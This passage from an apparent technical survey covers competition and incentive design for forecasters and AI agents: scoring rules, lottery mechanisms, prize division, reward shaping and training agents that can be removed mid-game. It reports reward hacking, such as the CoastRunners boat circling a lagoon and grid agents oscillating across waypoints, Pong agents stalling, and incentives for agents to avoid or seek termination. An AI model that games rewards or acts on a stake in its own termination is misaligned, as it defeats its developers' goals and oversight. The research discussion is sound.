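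*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that forecasters who care about beating someone else as well as about their own score should typically push their reported probabilities towards zero or one. Forecasters do misreport in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. This hurts the organiser because it distorts the forecasts and leads entrants to spend time studying each other instead of basketball.

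Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that the problem need not fade as the number of events grows, contrary to a common belief. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others have no information and report 50%. However many events there are, the expert does better by moving its reports halfway towards 50%. This is the opposite of exaggeration. The expert is already likely to win, so it benefits from reducing the effect of luck.

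Suppose the expert believes each of 32 events has a 90% chance, and all the others report 50%. If the expert reports 90%, it beats them as long as more than 70% of the events happen. If it reports 70%, it needs only more than 60% to happen. The honest report loses about once in 1,200 contests and the hedged one almost never, so a large distortion brings only a tiny gain. A forecaster that calculates perfectly would still hedge, but a training process with noisy rewards might never detect the difference.

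Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters are approximately honest when both think they can win and neither is too sure of what the other will report. These conditions are less likely to hold with a very large number of events, because the better forecaster then builds a clear lead.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a rule that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes can't make honesty strictly best for every forecaster. If there is one event with two possible outcomes and the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make wins in both outcomes, in one of them or in neither. A forecaster could hold infinitely many different beliefs, but there are only these few results, so many different reports must do equally well. Picking the winner partly at random solves this problem.

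*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the problem the lottery has to fix. An event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob gets the top score if the event happens and Charlie gets it if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her report is exactly right. If she reported 1 instead, she would win half the time.

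For a single event with n forecasters, the lottery has four steps:

1. Each forecaster reports a probability before anyone knows the outcome.
2. The organiser waits for the outcome and gives each report a score between 0 and 1, using a strictly proper rule such as the quadratic one.
3. Each forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser subtracts the average score of the other forecasters from its own score, divides the difference by n, and adds the result to that chance.
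4. The organiser draws the winner using these chances, which always sum to 1.

If the event happens, Alice scores 0.75, Bob 0.99 and Charlie 0.19. Bob and Charlie average 0.59, so Alice's chance is 1/3 + (0.75 − 0.59)/3, or 38.7%. Bob gets 50.7% and Charlie 10.7%. If the event doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap places and Alice still has 38.7%. Her overall chances under the two prize rules are:

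| Prize rule | Alice reports 0.5 | Alice reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score wins | 0% | 50% |
| Lottery | 38.7% | 30.3% |

The lottery works because Alice's chance of winning is a third of her own score plus an amount she can't influence. She therefore maximises her chance by maximising her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly. The method of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who used it for payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. Dividing each score by the total would also give chances that sum to 1, but the total differs between outcomes, so forecasters would be tempted to distort their reports.

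However, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event, award a point to its winner, and give the prize to whoever collects the most points. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1.

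This version needs stronger assumptions. Forecasters must believe that the events are unrelated, so that learning one outcome wouldn't change their forecasts of the others. Fifty state elections would fail this test because one national swing could affect them all. The scoring rule must have a lowest and a highest score, which excludes the popular logarithmic rule. Forecasters must also care only about winning, although their attitude to risk makes no difference when there is a single prize to win or lose. The analysis also treats each entrant as a separate party. A developer who enters ten copies of an agent gets ten tickets, so the organiser would also need to limit entry.

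### Improvements, and why nobody uses the lottery

The lottery needs a great many events. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number grows roughly as n log n, far below the original estimate of n² log n. They also proposed a second random rule that picks each forecaster with probability proportional to e raised to η times its total score. When η is small, a forecaster's chance of being picked rises almost linearly with its score on any one event, so it gains little from distorting a report. The rule is only approximately honest, since a forecaster may still do best by moving a report up to 4η away from its belief, but the number of events needed grows only as log n.

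Suppose there are 100 forecasters, and the organiser wants a 95% chance of picking one whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best. By their formulas, about 444,000 events are enough for the lottery and 166,000 for the approximate rule, with reports within 0.01 of the truth. Picking the top score would need only about 1,500 if everyone were honest. These are worst-case guarantees, so real contests may need fewer. Still, the Kaggle basketball contest had 442 forecasters and only the equivalent of 2,278 events. Random rules look more practical for machine-learning contests, where a test set can contain hundreds of thousands of items.

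Some organisers need to use the forecasts during the contest. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends the lottery to this case. Before each round, the organiser redraws a lottery for every past event. Each lottery picks one forecaster at random and may give it a penalty mark. The worse its forecast was, the more likely a mark is. The organiser then follows the forecaster with the fewest marks. Honesty is strictly best even for forecasters who care about being chosen many rounds later, again provided they treat the events as unrelated. Over time, the organiser's average loss approaches that of the best single forecaster.

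Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that, as far as they can tell, no meaningful competition has ever used either the lottery or the approximate rule. They attribute this to the randomness. An entrant with the best score would understandably object to losing a draw.

Their own proposal has no random element. It compares each forecast with a combined forecast from the other entrants, weighted towards those who proved accurate. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% would score very badly when judged against the outcome, but well when judged against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, this method predicted performance on new questions better than the standard ranking did.

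Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be a Nash equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies when honesty must be strictly best whatever the others do. But no organiser has the true probabilities, so the method uses a combined forecast instead, and nobody has yet proved that honesty is still an equilibrium with this substitute. The method also assumes that forecasters make independent errors. AI agents built on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, and scoring against the combined forecast would then penalise the one agent that got the answer right.

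### Dividing the purse

In many contests the organiser mainly wants entrants to work hard. Contest theory studies how to divide a fixed purse to encourage that effort. In the standard model, each agent chooses an effort, bears its cost and receives the prize for its rank. The best division depends on whether each extra unit of effort costs more than, the same as or less than the last.

Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, give a formula for the average effort in equilibrium. The table applies it to three identical agents who know each other's costs and compete for a purse of 100. (Efforts are comparable within a row but not between rows.)

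| Cost of effort x | Average effort with one prize of 100 | Average effort with two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| x², each unit costs more than the last | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| x, each unit costs the same | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| √x, each unit costs less than the last | 2,000 | 1,333 |

In all six cases the agents' total spending equals the whole purse, an average of 33.3 each. A single prize concentrates that spending in a few very large efforts, which is efficient if each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before. With identical agents, winner-take-all is therefore best when the cost of extra effort falls, and equal prizes for everyone except the last are best when it rises.

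Agents usually differ in ability, and each may have information only about its own. Baranski and Goel show that winner-take-all then produces the most effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last. An earlier survey of the field had conjectured that several prizes might be better. The result assumes that all agents draw their abilities independently from the same distribution, and it covers only money moved to first place. Moving money from fifth place to fourth, for example, encourages strong agents and discourages weak ones, so it can reduce average effort when most entrants are weak. There is no such general answer when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

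A lottery can also work well in very large contests, for a different reason. In *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, Valvassori Bolgè (2026) considers identical agents competing for a limited number of equal prizes. If the organiser can measure effort precisely, it gets the most total effort by setting a threshold and drawing the winners at random from those who reach it. Suppose there are 100 agents and ten prizes worth 100 each, and that effort x costs an agent x². Reaching a threshold of 10 costs 100, so only ten agents can break even and total effort is 100. Reaching a threshold of 3.16 costs about 10, so all 100 agents can break even with a one-in-ten chance of a prize, and total effort is 316. When measurements are noisier, Valvassori Bolgè finds that prizes should go to the best performers instead.

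*Behavioral Mechanism Design* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2014) leaves out the choice of effort. Its agents have a fixed quality and decide only whether to enter. If entry costs are the same for everyone, the best design gives equal prizes to many top entrants, but somewhat fewer than the purse divided by the entry cost. With a purse of 100 and an entry cost of 2, that means fewer than 50 prizes. If entry costs differ, the best design depends on what the organiser wants. Winner-take-all then guarantees that the best entry has, on average, at least a third of the quality that any other way of dividing the purse could attract.

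### Which assumptions fit AI agents

In all these models, whoever chooses the effort also pays for it and collects the prize. This describes developers better than agents. A developer who spends $10,000 on extra training loses that money if the agent comes second. A language model loses nothing by reasoning for longer during a match unless its reward or instructions penalize it. Dividing the purse differently won't make the model work harder unless the developer responds, perhaps by giving it a larger computing budget.

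If effort means computing power, its cost per unit is roughly constant, since developers buy it at a market price. Developers also rarely know one another's costs in full. Under these conditions, Baranski and Goel's result favours winner-take-all. But an organiser presumably wants better agents, not just more computing. If each extra point of performance takes more computing power than the last, it also costs more, and the result no longer applies. Suppose every developer needs the same computing power to reach a given performance, but each pays a different price per unit, which only it knows. In Baranski and Goel's model, winner-take-all then maximises the average amount of computing power used, however steeply the amount needed rises with performance, so it could lead to the most computing without producing the best agents.

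Contests between entrants with the same public AI model and similar hardware are closer to the case of identical agents. In these contests, several equal prizes should work better than one if each further gain in performance takes more resources than the last. Ghosh and Kleinberg's model fits a developer who enters a finished AI model unchanged. It also fits contests with a strict time or computing limit, such as StarSkirmish's original one-hour format, if every entrant uses the full allowance.

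Prize money may also be a small part of what developers compete for. A company that sells its model gains publicity from first place, and the organiser can't divide publicity as it divides money. Ten equal cash prizes may then have much the same effect as a winner-take-all prize, including giving developers reasons to gamble and to harm rivals. An organiser can reduce this effect by publishing margins of error and declaring a tie when the leaders are too close to separate. In a two-group tournament, though, publishing the scores would make it easier for outsiders to merge the two groups' rankings.

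## Adding intermediate rewards in training

An agent that is still learning to play gets little guidance from a prize awarded only at the end of a contest. Suppose an agent has to make ten correct two-way choices to win. Choosing at random, it wins about one match in 1,024, and until its first win it gets the same reward for a match with nine correct choices as for one with none. When it does win, the training rule given earlier makes every action in that match more probable, whether or not the action helped. An agent that never beats its opponent gets the same reward R after every match, so R equals the typical reward b and the agent's parameters don't change.

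Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to a goal. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) simulated a factory in which four agents carried items from machine to machine. Training did not converge when agents earned 5 for each completed item, minus 0.1 per step, but it did when they instead earned 1 for each processing task.

### When bonuses replace the goal

An agent can learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of pursuing the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players are meant to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the points, assuming a high score would mean a good race.

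The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they returned, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It scored 20% more than human players on average without needing to finish.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players or learn from human feedback. For a developer who wants to keep the bonuses, the simplest fix is to reward finishing and take back the bonus for a target whenever the agent leaves it behind, so that a lap of the lagoon earns nothing.

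### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The developer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which should be higher the more promising the state is. For each move from *s* to *s′*, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives immediately.

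In an example race with four states, the start, marker 1, marker 2 and the finish have potentials of 0, 20, 40 and 0, and γ is 0.9. The added reward is 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 for moving to marker 1, 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16 for moving on to marker 2, and 0.9 × 0 − 40 = −40 for finishing. Discounted back to the start, these rewards are 18, 14.4 and −32.4, which add up to zero.

The same happens on any route. When the agent arrives in a state it receives a credit for that state's potential, and when it leaves it pays an equal charge, once both are discounted to the start. Only the two ends of the route remain:

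F(*s*₀, *s*₁) + γF(*s*₁, *s*₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ) = γᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), where *s*ₜ is the state after the last of T moves.

If the route ends at the finish, the first term is zero. If the agent circles forever, the first term shrinks towards zero because γᵀ does. Either way, the added rewards total −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In this race that is 0. If the start had a potential of 5, every route would lose 5, so the best route would not change.

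The table compares this with a flat bonus of 20 for every arrival at a marker, when finishing is worth 100. The figures are total discounted rewards.

| Reward | Finish directly | Circle between the markers for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing only | 81 | 0 |
| Finishing plus flat bonuses | 119 | 200 |
| Finishing plus potential-based shaping | 81 | 0 |

Shaping that adds nothing overall can still speed up learning, because the agent gets information sooner. It earns 18 on its first move instead of waiting until the finish for a reward. The ideal potential is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it plays well from then on. Here that is 81 at the start, 90 at marker 1 and 100 at marker 2. With these potentials, every correct move has a shaped reward of exactly 0, while turning back from marker 2 has a shaped reward of -19, so the agent can tell good moves from bad ones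 without looking ahead. A developer who knew these values would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential is an estimate based on, for example, the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

The cancellation is easy to break by accident. The potential must be zero wherever the game ends, including at a time limit, or an agent could gain by being at marker 2 when time runs out. It must also be zero when an organiser removes an agent mid-game, because the game ends there for that agent. Shaping and training must also use the same γ. If the training algorithm uses 0.9 but the developer computes the shaping with 1, each step forward earns 20 and each step back loses 20, but the losses come later, so the algorithm discounts them more. Circling for ever is then worth about 29, and would be the best strategy if the reward for finishing were only 25. Ritz and colleagues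 used mismatched values of 1 and 0.95 in most of their experiments. They judged the practical effect negligible in their factory, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### One potential for each agent

Shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria in a competition unchanged if each agent *i*'s added reward has the form γΦᵢ(*s′*) − Φᵢ(*s*), with zero potential at the end. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) prove this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, as do Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Each agent may have its own reward and its own potential Φᵢ.

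If the other agents' strategies are held fixed, shaping changes any agent *i*'s total reward by the same amount, −Φᵢ(*s*₀), whatever strategy it plays. The ranking of its strategies therefore stays the same, and so do its best replies. Since every agent in an equilibrium plays a best reply to the others, shaping does not change the equilibria.

Developers who train agents against one another can therefore shape their own agent's reward without asking the others to do the same, and the potentials needn't match. In StarCraft, one agent's potential might depend on the size of its army and another's on the territory it controls. The shaped rewards then no longer sum to zero, as the rewards for winning and losing do, but the equilibria are still those of the original game.

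Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, that added rewards without this form change the equilibrium in at least one game. For example, suppose the bonuses on a detour add up to 10 more than the bonus on the direct route. In a game where the direct route is worth 5 more before bonuses, an agent trained with them takes the detour. Bonuses without this form may still be harmless in a particular game, but the developer has to analyse that game to find out.

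### What the theorem leaves open

A game can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch each agent picks *a* or *b*, and they get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either letter. A mismatch is not, because the first agent could do better by playing safe.

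Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured mismatching reduced it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe branch instead of mismatching. The theorem had ruled out the worst outcome, but it didn't prevent the agents from losing a better one. With flat bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, the agents did learn to mismatch. A mismatch was then worth 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch.

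The misleading potential also sped up learning. Agents trained with it settled after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 for the unshaped agents. Fast convergence is therefore poor evidence that a potential is good.

The same paper also shows that, for agents that learn by keeping a table of estimated values, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the table before training starts. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which helps explain why it matters so much. An agent learning alone can correct a bad guess with enough experience, at least in simple problems where learning is sure to find the best policy. When several agents learn together, each agent's guess affects what it tries early on, the others adapt to those choices, and the group may never return to the equilibrium it missed.

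Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves undesirable equilibria too. In the earlier example of two agents that could build a bot or copy one, the only equilibrium was for both to copy, and shaping would preserve it. To get agents that build, the organiser has to change the rewards in a way that doesn't cancel out, for instance by taking the prize away from copiers.

### Changing the game itself

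An older experiment with the video game Pong shows how much such a change can do. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents, one for each paddle, using only the screen images and their rewards. An agent that missed the ball always got −1, and its opponent got a reward ρ, which the researchers varied from 1 to −1. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary Pong, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1 both lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

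This is not potential-based shaping, because the changes accumulate. Lowering ρ from 1 to −1 reduces the scorer's reward by 2 every time it scores, and no later reward offsets the reduction. The equilibria can therefore change, and the agents' behaviour changed a great deal. After each point, the agent that had just scored had to press a button to serve. The table gives averages over ten games for most of the values tested.

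| Reward for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

With ρ at −1, the agents learned to hit the ball straight across the screen. In some rallies both moved to the top edge and kept the ball going almost indefinitely. The edge helped because the agents occasionally made random moves, and a paddle at the edge could move in only one direction.

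The agents also learned not to serve whenever ρ was zero or negative. A wait of about 400 frames is what one would expect if they never chose to serve and only those random moves launched the ball. When winning a point brings no positive reward, the safest way to avoid losing one is not to play. A designer who removes the reward for winning to make agents less aggressive may get agents that stall.

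The agents served promptly at ρ = 0.5, which is a little surprising. Two equally good players each win half the points, so each should expect (ρ − 1)/2 per point, which is negative for any ρ below 1. The agents probably overestimated their future rewards. In ordinary Pong, where evenly matched players should expect about 0, Tampuu and colleagues found that both agents predicted rewards near 0.5 in most situations. A game's equilibria are therefore only a rough guide to how imperfect learners will play it.

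Rally length changes abruptly in the shift from competition to cooperation, although Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, an article by members of the same team, describes the shift as smooth. The average rally gets shorter as ρ drops from 1 to 0, recovers slightly, then jumps from 6 hits to more than 400 between −0.5 and −0.75. The standard deviation at −0.75 is 535, larger than the average, because the agents only sometimes reached the endless rally. A designer who tested only a few values of ρ could easily miss a jump like this.

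### Shaping rewards built automatically

Writing a good potential by hand takes knowledge of the game, and recent work tries to automate it. Two examples from 2025 and 2026 have guarantees about equilibria, but their experiments used cooperating agents, not rivals that learn against each other.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing AI model to supply the potential. The agents control all 11 players of a simulated football team against a scripted opponent and receive game rewards only for goals, in episodes of up to 3,000 steps. At each step, CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, compares an image of the pitch with a written instruction, such as one to attack cooperatively. A closer match gives a higher potential. Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model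 processes a replay and selects the next instruction from a prepared list.

By the end of training, the method's agents won more often than those trained with three standard algorithms or with a version that used a hand-made potential, which rated positions on the pitch using data from the 2018 World Cup. On the easier task, they learned more slowly than most of the others, perhaps because they were also learning to pass and keep formation.

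The added reward is potential-based, so the paper claims that it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Switching instructions changes the potential during training, which the original proofs did not allow. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the proofs to changing potentials. The potential terms still cancel if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one added when it arrived.

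Even so, different instructions produced visibly different play. An instruction to attack led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more completed passes. This is consistent with the theorem because the game is so large that training stops well short of the best possible play, and shaping influences where it stops. Agents trained without shaping often got stuck on a crude strategy in which one player dribbled towards goal while the rest wandered off. For agents like these, the effect of shaping on exploration probably matters more than the guarantee about equilibria.

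Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, instead learn the shaping reward from the agents' own experience. The method alternates between two steps:

1. The agents play and learn using the current shaping reward, which replaces the game's own reward entirely.
2. The system takes pairs of short recordings, checks which one earned more in the real game, and adjusts the shaping reward to rank them the same way.

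Abboud and Gal prove that the new reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks every possible course of play exactly as the original does, for each agent and against any fixed strategies of the others. A network trained on a sample of recordings will only approximate this ranking. The proof also requires a game without chance, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 under the original reward, and 0, 9 and 10 under the learned one. The order is the same, and an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 in both cases. But that is more than the middle outcome is worth under the original reward, and less than it is worth under the learned one. Opponents that randomise their moves, as good players of many competitive games must, introduce the same problem.

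In the tests, 8, 16 or 32 agents had to reach a series of destinations on a grid without blocking one another. They earned 0.01 for each waypoint on their route but received these rewards only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two training algorithms, ARMS agents collected 2,156 in total by the end of training. Agents with a distance-based potential collected 1,307, and unshaped agents 1,213. ARMS had no advantage when agents received each reward immediately. On 50 new maps, ARMS agents also collided less often.

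However, with the exploration setting that produced those totals, the 16 ARMS agents together reached only about one destination every two episodes of 256 steps. They had learned to step back and forth across a waypoint, collecting its reward every other move, like the boat in the lagoon. The flaw was in the game's own waypoint reward, and a method that learns to imitate a reward will also reproduce its loopholes. Making the agents explore more raised the figure to about eight destinations per episode, though results varied widely between runs. The paper reports arrivals only for ARMS agents, so it doesn't establish that they reached more destinations than the other two groups. A developer who looked only at the reward totals would have picked the oscillating agents as the best of the three groups.

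## Training agents that can be removed mid-game

Removing an agent partway through a game changes what it learns, even without an explicit penalty, because the agent receives no further rewards. If its continuation value (the total future reward it can expect by staying) is positive, removal lowers its expected total reward. But many developers give agents a small negative reward at each step to discourage delay. An agent in a bad position may then have a negative continuation value, in which case removal raises its expected total reward.

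### Paying agents by the step

Suppose an agent has three options. It can break a rule, in which case the organiser removes it at once and deducts 10. It can play properly for the remaining 20 steps, with a 30% chance of a win worth 10. Or it can stall, which stretches the game to 60 steps and gives up any chance of winning. Its expected rewards depend heavily on what it earns per step:

| Reward per step | Break the rule | Play to win | Stall |
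|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −17 | −60 |
| 0 | −10 | 3 | 0 |
| +1 | −10 | 23 | 60 |

The agent does best by playing to win only when the reward per step is zero. At −1 per step, it does better by leaving early, because 20 steps lose it more reward than the penalty does and its small chance of winning doesn't make up the difference. At +1, it does best by stalling. If every game lasted exactly 20 steps and no agent could leave, adding 1 to each step's reward would raise every strategy's total by 20 and leave their ranking unchanged. When an agent can influence how long it stays, the same addition favours strategies that keep it in the game longer.

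In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an idealised agent, which knows exactly how its environment works, avoids termination or seeks it. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate termination, as long as some other action earns something. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. This is because termination is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever, which is the worst possible future when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

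The size of the effect has a simple formula, which comes from Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If V(r) is the total discounted reward, adding a constant κ to every step gives

(1 − γ)V(r + κ) = (1 − γ)V(r) + κP,

where P is the probability that the agent is still in the game at a random moment (γ determines how late that moment tends to be). With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, raising P from 50% to 90% is worth an extra 4 points.

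Milosevic and colleagues use this effect deliberately. When an agent exceeds a limit, their training program multiplies its current reward and all later rewards by a number between 0 and 1. An agent with 50 points still to earn and a multiplier of 0.9 loses 5 of those points but stays in the game. They used the method to train a simulated body with 90 muscles to walk within limits on forces and joint loads. The method produced its most natural gait after 21 million training steps, while an existing method took 90 million. A developer could treat rule breaches the same way, but only if rewards are never negative. Shrinking negative rewards would benefit the agent, so it would learn to break the rules.

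Developers can also introduce step rewards unintentionally. Some train agents to imitate experts, using a second network that rewards each action for resembling the expert's. In one common version, the reward is always positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert reaches a goal in two moves. By the paper's figures, an agent that goes back once and repeats the first move earns about 37% more than the expert, even though the backward move earns nothing. Another common version makes every reward negative, which encourages agents to end the game early. The paper's remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the game ends instead of assuming that this reward is zero.

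The simplest remedy in a competition is to base rewards on results alone, with no reward or penalty for each step. A developer who needs a per-step penalty can also apply it to the steps a removed agent misses. In the example, the total penalty would then be 30 for breaking the rule and 17 for playing on. A flat penalty for removal has to exceed the largest total step penalty an agent could avoid by leaving, so a flat penalty of 10 would be enough with 5 steps left but not with 20.

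### Shaping rewards at removal

Potential-based shaping cancels out at removal, as at any other ending, only if the final potential is zero. Suppose γ is 1, and an agent starts at a potential of 0, climbs to 8 and is then removed. Before the last move is scored, it has collected 8 points of shaping reward. Setting the final potential to zero makes the shaping reward on the last move 0 − 8 = −8, which brings the total back to 0. If the program leaves out this last term, the agent keeps the 8 extra points.

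Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to the final potential, the only part of the shaping total that an agent can still influence. In one example, an agent can choose between an ending with no reward, to which the developer has given a potential of 1,000, and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward for the last move is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

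Giving no shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, fails because the agent keeps whatever potential it had just before the end, like the 8 points above. Giving every ending the same non-zero potential works without discounting if every game ends, but fails with discounting. With γ at 0.9, a final potential of 10 is worth 5.9 to an agent that finishes after 5 moves but only 1.2 to one that finishes after 20, so the agent would learn to hurry towards any ending, including removal.

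With several agents, leaving a nonzero potential at the end of a game can create a new equilibrium. Grześ shows this with a matching game that Boutilier published in 1999 and Devlin and Kudenko later used. Suppose a mismatch ends the game with a penalty of 10, and the final state keeps a potential of 30. Without discounting, a mismatch is then worth 20, more than a match or the safe branch, and neither agent gains by changing its choice. Lu and colleagues list zero potential at the end as a condition of their theorem, but Grześ points out that they don't explain why it matters.

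The rule doesn't require games of equal length, which is useful when an organiser can remove agents at any time. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends it to bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations, which can depend on everything an agent has seen. In two small test environments, the corrected bonuses kept agents from settling on a worse strategy.

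### Credit after removal

Sometimes an agent should accept removal for the sake of its team. It might hold off an attack long enough for its teammates to win, but be removed before they do. If the training program ends the agent's record at removal, the agent never receives the reward for winning and learns to avoid the sacrifice. Cohen, Teng and colleagues call this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

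The usual solution is to keep a removed agent's record open until its team's game ends, filling its place with a placeholder such as a row of zeros, so that the team's reward reaches every member. This gives the right incentive but makes learning harder. The network that predicts how well the team will do has to learn to ignore placeholders, and the same row of zeros can precede a win or a loss. The program also needs room for the largest possible team, and it stores and processes data for removed agents.

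Cohen and colleagues used a toy task to demonstrate the difficulty. A network had to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with placeholders in the empty slots. The network took longer to learn when more slots could be empty. When the placeholder was 0.4, the network could not fully solve the task, because 0.4 could also be a real entry. A network with attention, a mechanism that can process a list of any length, needed no placeholders and learned faster.

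Their method, MA-POCA, applies the same idea to agents that share a reward:

1. At each step, a central network estimates the team's future reward from the observations of the agents still in the game. Only training uses this network.
2. The program combines the rewards that followed with the network's later estimates to get a target for that step, even if the team has lost or gained members in between.
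3. For each agent, a second network estimates the team's reward from the other agents' observations and actions and this agent's observation, but not its action.
4. The program subtracts the second estimate from the target. If the difference is positive, the agent's action becomes more probable.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and the team has a 40% chance of winning before accounting for one agent's action. If that agent sacrifices itself and the others' chance rises to 70%, the sacrifice gets a credit of 0.3. The agent's policy therefore improves even though the agent has left the game by the time the team wins.

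Cohen and colleagues at the game-technology company Unity compared MA-POCA with two other methods, COMA and PPO, on four cooperative games. COMA is similar to MA-POCA, and they ran it with rows of zeros as placeholders. PPO is a standard algorithm, which they used to train each agent on its own record.

In one of the games, Dungeon Escape, five agents must leave a room through a locked door. One of them must run into the dragon that holds the key, which removes both the agent and the dragon, and a teammate must then carry the key to the door. The PPO agents learned to use the key but not to sacrifice themselves. They escaped about half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident, and their results got worse as they learned to avoid it. COMA agents eventually found the best strategy, but MA-POCA agents found it much sooner and more consistently.

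In another game, Baton Pass, an agent collects an orb and presses a button, which creates the next orb and a new agent to collect it. The old agent can no longer contribute and may block the others, but it can leave through an exit. The team earns 1 for each orb and loses 0.000125 per step for every agent still present. This penalty is meant to make agents leave once they have finished their work. It is safer here because the team shares all rewards, so an agent that left before pressing the button would also lose its share of the later orbs. MA-POCA again clearly outperformed COMA.

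MA-POCA also learned slightly faster in the two games without removal, where COMA needed no placeholders, so attention itself may explain part of the advantage. The researchers built both removal games themselves because they found no suitable ones, and they didn't test death masking, a variant that adds the agent's number to the row of zeros. COMA eventually reached the best strategy, so if a developer's placeholders already work, switching to MA-POCA should speed up training but won't necessarily produce better agents.

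It is unclear how widely developers have adopted MA-POCA. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the MA-POCA paper, and *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) discusses credit assignment in systems that agents can join or leave. These papers suggest that the problem is still open, but they don't show which solution has become standard.

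Rivals can also need credit after they are removed. If an organiser ranks agents by points and removes the leader for the last few rounds, the leader's final place depends on whether anyone overtakes it. In that case, its record should stay open until the ranking is final.

### Removal and time limits

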